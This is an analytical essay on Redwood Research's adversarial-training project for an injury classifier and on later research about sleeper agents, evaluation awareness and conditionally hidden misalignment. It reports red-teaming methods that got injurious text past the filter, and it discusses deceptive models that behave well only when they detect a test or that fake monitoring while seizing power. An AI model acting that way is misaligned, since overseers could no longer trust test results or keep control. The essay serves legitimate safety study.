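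One success is weak evidence of the average time. Someone who succeeds once in 210 minutes could easily have a true average of 100 minutes, which would mean the tool made the work only five times as fast. The later experiment, with more contractors, measured a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.7 times. Contractors still said the work was much more frustrating without the tool.

When Redwood announced its results, it also said the tool-assisted attack was about 1,000 times cheaper than random sampling. Finding one failure of the baseline filter by labelling random outputs would cost about $10,000, whereas a contractor with the tool could find one in 13 minutes, for about $8. A reader objected in the comments that the comparison was unfair, because contractors trying to fool the filter without the tool would also succeed far more often than 0.003% of the time.

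Ziegler agreed and pointed to the new measurements. At the same hourly rate, 20 minutes without the tool would cost about $12. So nearly all of the saving came from having a person deliberately look for failures, and the tool reduced the cost by a further third. Ziegler also had the impression, though not a measurement, that the tool helped much more when the team was looking for flagrant failures.

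### Whether a doubling is enough

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, questioned the main result. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, so that a person without tools could not find a failure. Redwood had only doubled the effort needed to find one. Several doublings might eventually make a system safe, but he guessed that the first was much easier to achieve than later ones would be. He was tempted to conclude that these techniques had not substantially increased robustness.

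The figures support Ziegler's view. If a developer wanted an unaided attacker to need a working year, or about 2,000 hours, to find one failure, the time would have to double between eleven and twelve more times from 44 minutes. Redwood's first doubling took almost 19,000 adversarial snippets. At the rates the team recorded, contractors would have needed between 650 and 1,100 hours to produce the injurious rewrites from the third round alone.

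Ziegler replied that the team had made "some real progress" on defence but that he had "100%" hoped for more. He thought the classifier was robust compared with ordinary machine learning models, most of which are trivial to break. He guessed that a person without tools would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure, though nobody had tried this on the final classifier. The team later measured a time of 44 minutes, but most of the contractors' attacks were vague or borderline, so this shows that failures of some kind were easy to find without contradicting his guess.

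His main explanation was the classifier's size. He thought 4,900 tool-assisted examples were not many for a model with 304 million parameters, and expected much larger models to learn far more from each example. Larger models also cost more to build, so a developer could spend more on adversarial training without greatly increasing the total cost. In the paper, Ziegler and colleagues were less optimistic about larger models. They expected them to do substantially better, but thought researchers would still be in qualitatively the same situation, because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

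Later work supports part of Ziegler's explanation. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), from the research organisation FAR AI, found that larger models were clearly more robust than smaller ones after adversarial training, but that size helped little when models had trained only on ordinary data. A bigger classifier would probably have benefited more from training on Redwood's attacks, but Redwood left that experiment to future work.

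## What Ziegler concluded about preventing catastrophes

Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for many nines of reliability. Adversarial training doubled the time an attack took but did not measurably improve reliability on ordinary stories, which he thought unsurprising in hindsight.

Redwood had sounded more confident in May 2022. Its announcement described the work as progress towards techniques that might make deceptive alignment substantially less likely. The announcement listed among its main results that adversarial training had not hurt performance on ordinary stories, and only then mentioned that the training had not helped.

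On 17 September, four weeks after the interview came out, Ziegler posted a reassessment under his forum name, dmz. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) said that the tone of the announcement had been too positive and that the team regretted "giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished". They thought success would have been the first demonstration of a deep learning system avoiding a hard-to-formalise catastrophe with extremely high reliability, but they had fallen well short. Redwood added a correction to the top of the announcement.

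Buck Shlegeris later explained the tone in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, where he and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt discuss the organisation's early mistakes. Shlegeris says Redwood felt pressure to look strong and competent because it was competing with Anthropic for recruits, and he considers this a mistake. Habryka, who had questioned the original result, wrote that he was glad to see the correction and had noticed no similar errors from Redwood since.

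### What the follow-up tests found

Two of the quick follow-up results in the reassessment made the classifier look worse.

For the first, Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, used the rewriting tool to look for a blatant failure. In one result, a couple quietly admire the light and flowers in a garden, and the completion begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", followed by nonsense about patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The classifier scored this at 0.10%, below its threshold. Thomas had produced the nonsense by going over the words several times and swapping in whatever lowered the score most.

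The search took about 40 minutes. Contractors using the same tool needed 26 minutes on average to get anything past the final classifier, and most of what they found was vague. This is only one example from an expert attacker, but it shows that the remaining failures were not all borderline.

The second came from a test of whether the classifier had learned that the contractors' rewrites described injuries. If it had, it should have scored similar rewrites above 50%. Ziegler and colleagues tested it on 1,513 rewrites that they had kept out of the training data. Labellers had judged 67% of these rewrites injurious, but the classifier scored more than 99% of them below 50%.

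This is compatible with the earlier finding that the final classifier caught most of the attacks aimed at its predecessors, because the classifier only had to score a text above about 0.18% to catch it. Training had apparently raised many scores past that threshold but left them far below 50%.

### Learning the attack instead of the injury

Ziegler suspected that much of the improvement came from the classifier recognising features typical of the contractors' attacks. If so, it would be more likely to flag text in that style without being any better at recognising injuries elsewhere.

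About 10% of the ordinary snippets in the training data were injurious, compared with 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites. A classifier could therefore easily learn to reduce its errors by giving a higher score to anything that read like a rewrite. The team did not test this explanation. One test would be to have contractors use the tool on harmless text and see whether those scores rose too.

Ziegler thought more frequent retraining would have helped. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, and many contractors found a simple trick and kept using it. With many small rounds, the classifier would have learned each trick quickly and forced the contractors to find others. Eventually it would have blocked anything recognisable as an attack, so the contractors would have had to describe injuries in text that looked ordinary, and the classifier could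 have improved only by recognising the injuries. Ziegler expected that even much more powerful systems might learn to resist particular attacks without becoming robust in general.

He also blamed the instructions. The team had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they produced borderline cases. Rewarding them for the most blatant injury they could get past the filter would have produced better training data.

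Because of these choices, the team did not think it had a proper negative result either. The small model, the mostly borderline attacks and the single update could each explain the failure. The reassessment concluded only that nobody should expect robustness in a difficult setting while "making lots of mistakes". That is fair, but a year's work left the main question open. The experiment gives little reason to think that a better-executed attempt would fail, though it provides no direct evidence that one would succeed.

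### A narrow catastrophe inside a wide margin

Ziegler told Filan that he had learned two lessons about choosing a task. The first was to define the real catastrophe narrowly, then train the classifier to reject a broader set of cases that includes it. A classifier that learns to do this can make mistakes near the edge of the broader set without letting a catastrophe through.

The exploding eyes would count as an injury under almost any definition. One of the contractors' typical attacks is less explicit. A woman has just needed several attempts to slit someone's throat, and in the completion she tells a companion that "you made it look so damned easy yesterday", which implies that the companion slit a throat the day before. With a safety margin, the team would have trained the classifier to reject both texts but counted only the first as a failure in the final test.

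Redwood used the broad definition for both purposes, so it had no margin. Any mistake at the edge of the definition counted as a failure, and the contractors spent most of their effort on such cases. Filan suggested that the project had the safety margin without the core failure, and Ziegler agreed that this was one way to put it.

A narrower definition would have made the results clearer but harder to measure. If only vivid descriptions counted, none of the four injuries that the classifiers missed on ordinary stories would have qualified. But even with no misses among the roughly 73,000 test snippets that the baseline classifier accepted, the true failure rate could have been as high as 0.004%, so the team would have had to rely almost entirely on deliberate attacks to compare its classifiers.

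It is also less clear where to draw the line for a real AI system. Ziegler expected catastrophes to be a small part of everything such a system might do, but he had answered Filan's objection about steering by saying that early preparation for a later failure was already unacceptable. The narrow definition is no longer very narrow if it includes this preparation, but if preparation falls only in the margin, developers would have to tolerate missing some of it.

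### Failures that take skill

The second lesson was to study what Ziegler called competent catastrophes, which require skilled, coherent action. His example was a system that hacks the data centre it runs in and makes the monitoring look normal while it accumulates power. A system is very unlikely to do this by accident.

Redwood's classifier could fail simply because it did not understand a scene. A larger model would have understood more scenes and scored better, but that would have taught the team little about whether a system that does understand will behave well. Ziegler expected failures of understanding to become rarer as AI systems improved, but thought failures of intent might not go away and would become more dangerous.

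The reassessment suggested two changes to the task. The team could have counted only vividly described injuries, and it could have trained the generator to avoid them instead of relying on a filter. A classifier that doesn't understand injuries will let them through. A generator, however, will rarely describe an injury vividly without some understanding of how people describe injuries, so it should also be able to learn to avoid them.

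Quintin Pope, a reader of the reassessment, ran a small test that supports Ziegler's diagnosis. Pope gave GPT-3 the text about the exploding eyes and asked whether it contained violence or injury. GPT-3 got it wrong when asked directly, but found the injury when the prompt told it to go through the text step by step. Pope had adjusted the prompt's wording, and a more common version often produced confused reasoning.

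Thomas replied that a different model would naturally get this example right, because the attack had targeted Redwood's classifier. He thought the more important question was how easily someone could find a new failure by attacking GPT-3 with the same tools. Pope answered that GPT-3 had also failed until it wrote out its reasoning, so the reasoning had made the difference. Both points hold, since the test suggests that the classifier misunderstood the example, but not that a reasoning classifier would be hard to attack.

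Pope also pointed out that a model that reasons and then answers yes or no does not give a score, so it is unclear how to make it conservative. Pope suggested running the model several times and rejecting the text if enough answers were yes. Setting a threshold as low as Redwood's 0.18% this way would take more than 550 runs per sentence. Another reader, Sam Marks, proposed training a classifier on the text together with the model's reasoning, which would produce a score.

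### Whether needing skill makes a failure easy to avoid

Ziegler and his colleagues argued that, with "the right incentives", it should be easy for an AI system to avoid a competent catastrophe, because it "just" has to not cause one. They considered this one of the core reasons for optimism about alignment.

The argument assumes that causing the catastrophe takes skill. This is plausible for an AI takeover, but it leaves out cases where a system with access to something dangerous does irreversible harm through a misunderstanding.

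The next step in the argument is that a system with the necessary skill will understand what it is doing. It must understand some of it, since falsifying monitoring data, for example, requires knowing what the operators expect to see. But the argument also requires the system to recognise that its operators would forbid the action, and being able to carry out an action does not guarantee that.

The most convincing part of the argument is that a system can refrain from a catastrophic action if it recognises the action. Redwood's classifier had to understand thousands of ways a person can get hurt, whereas a system that might hack its data centre can always leave the data centre alone. Refraining takes no special ability, though the system may do a task less well if the forbidden action is the best way to complete it.

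The weakest step in the argument is the last, that the right incentives will make the system refrain. A reader, Kay Kozaronek, asked what the right incentives were and requested an example, but got no answer in the discussion. The obvious candidate is to penalise the system whenever it attempts something catastrophic in training. A deceptively aligned system could avoid the penalty by behaving well whenever it might be in training, and its skill would help it work out when people were watching. So Ziegler's argument shows that a capable system would be able to behave well, but developers would still have to make it do so and check whether they had succeeded.

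Later research complicates his expectation that accidents will fade. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

On a multiple-choice question, bias is a tendency to pick the same wrong answer every time, and variance is a tendency to answer inconsistently. Failures that come mostly from bias look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, while those that come mostly from variance look more like industrial accidents. In one artificial environment, variance made up a growing share of the error as models got larger, and eventually most of it.

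Accidents can become rarer even as they make up a larger share of errors. Suppose a model's total error falls from 10 to 2 while the share from variance rises from 40% to 80%. The error from variance, which is the accidental part, still falls from 4 to 1.6, while the systematic part falls from 6 to 0.4. Ziegler could therefore be right that accidents will become rarer but wrong to expect most of the remaining failures to be deliberate.

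### When nobody can write down the failing input

Ordinary adversarial training requires someone to find an input that makes the model fail. In the paper's example of a trigger hidden in a hash, only about one input in 2⁸⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁴, would make the model misbehave. Someone testing a billion inputs a second would need around 38 million years to find one. Ziegler and colleagues add that such an input could still turn up in a large deployment, but this is hard to believe if it happens only by chance, because even at a trillion inputs a day the average wait would be more than three billion years.

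Redwood's announcement had a better example, which Filan partly remembered in the interview. A model might misbehave when it sees a valid copy of the Bitcoin blockchain long enough to suggest that the year is 2030. Extending Bitcoin's public record of transactions takes so much computing that nobody in 2022 could have forged one of that length, but the real one would exist by 2030.

In relaxed adversarial training, the team's proposed remedy, an attacker might instead submit a "pseudo-input", which stands for a situation without being a text that anyone could actually type. The idea resembles relaxation in mathematics, where one replaces a difficult set of possibilities X with a larger set Z that is easier to search. If f measures how badly the model behaves, then

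max f(x) over X ≤ max f(z) over Z.

If the model behaves acceptably throughout Z, it also does so throughout X, including on inputs that nobody can find. But Z also contains situations that can never arise, and training the model to handle them may reduce its performance for no benefit.

Researchers have since tried a related method called latent adversarial training. Instead of changing the text, they disturb the model's internal activity h by some amount δ and train the model to behave well anyway. In symbols, they choose the model's weights to minimise

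max L(h + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the training loss and ε limits the size of the disturbance. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) applies this to the fourth layer of Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In principle, such a disturbance could put a model into the state that the Bitcoin record would cause, without anyone having to forge the record. But the method offers no guarantee that this state is within the limit, or that the search will find it.

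### What Redwood did next

Rubi Hudson, another reader, asked why Redwood was stopping when it had so many ideas for improvement. Ziegler replied that the changes would mean starting almost from scratch, and that the team could learn faster from simpler tasks. The team had switched to studying failures that a short program could recognise, so it no longer had to wait for contractors. It wanted to know how best to search for failures, how often to retrain, whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones, and whether any simple form of relaxed adversarial training works.

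Ziegler had told Filan that the team would then return to harder tasks. He also mentioned very early signs that studying the internals of these small models could suggest new attacks. But Redwood appears to have largely dropped adversarial training before returning to anything like the injury project. Greenblatt worked on the theory of relaxed adversarial training for a while and says it "didn't go anywhere".

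Looking back in the podcast, Shlegeris says the injury project went "kind of surprisingly badly". He thinks Redwood should have expected its first machine learning paper to be poor and started with a one-month project. He also regrets how little influence the work had. Developers now build robust classifiers in broadly similar ways, but Ethan Perez of Anthropic told him that the paper had not had much influence on Constitutional Classifiers. Greenblatt's impression is that developers now rely much more on language models to write attacks, as Filan had suggested they might.

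### Models that can recognise a test

Ziegler's hopes for adversarial training depend partly on whether a model can distinguish a constructed situation from a real one. If it can, it could behave well in every test developers devise.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench* by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript and used the answers to score how much the transcript looked like a test. The models scored a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen real conversation 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the closed models, the newest from each developer did best, so current models may well do better.

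*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that all of them represented test prompts and real ones differently. A simple classifier could tell the two apart from that activity.

A deceptive system would have to be nearly certain that a situation was real before it misbehaved, and an average score does not show how often a model could reach that certainty. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so they measured whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it thinks about the question unprompted or acts on the answer.

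The evidence on whether models act on their awareness of being tested is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments. In some, researchers changed how strongly a model represented being tested, or edited its reasoning about being tested, and its behaviour changed, though not always in the same direction. In another, adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on open models' answers.

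Models also differ in how often they mention that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues write that Anthropic reported Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing so in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. But the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did not often say it was convinced it was in a safety test. This is only weak reassurance, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

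### Removing bad behaviour or hiding it

Redwood's suspicion about its classifier raises the broader question of whether training removes a fault or only makes it harder to see. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that deliberately planted misbehaviour can survive safety training, including adversarial training.

Misbehaviour can also become hidden when nobody plants a trigger. Training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, a remedy other researchers had proposed. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code.

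The researchers then asked the same questions but told the model to put its answer in a code template. When insecure code made up only 20% of the training data, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned. The template was unrelated to the questions but resembled the bad training examples. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations also passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained such cues.

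These experiments were small and artificial, and the remedies did some good, since they made misbehaviour less common even when the cues were present. The researchers also did not use adversarial training, which would have meant searching for the remaining failures and training on them. Their results in some ways support doing so, because a deliberate search found a problem that ordinary tests missed. But Dubiński and colleagues knew which training data had caused the misbehaviour, so they knew what kind of cue to try. A developer who did not know the cause would have much less idea where to look.
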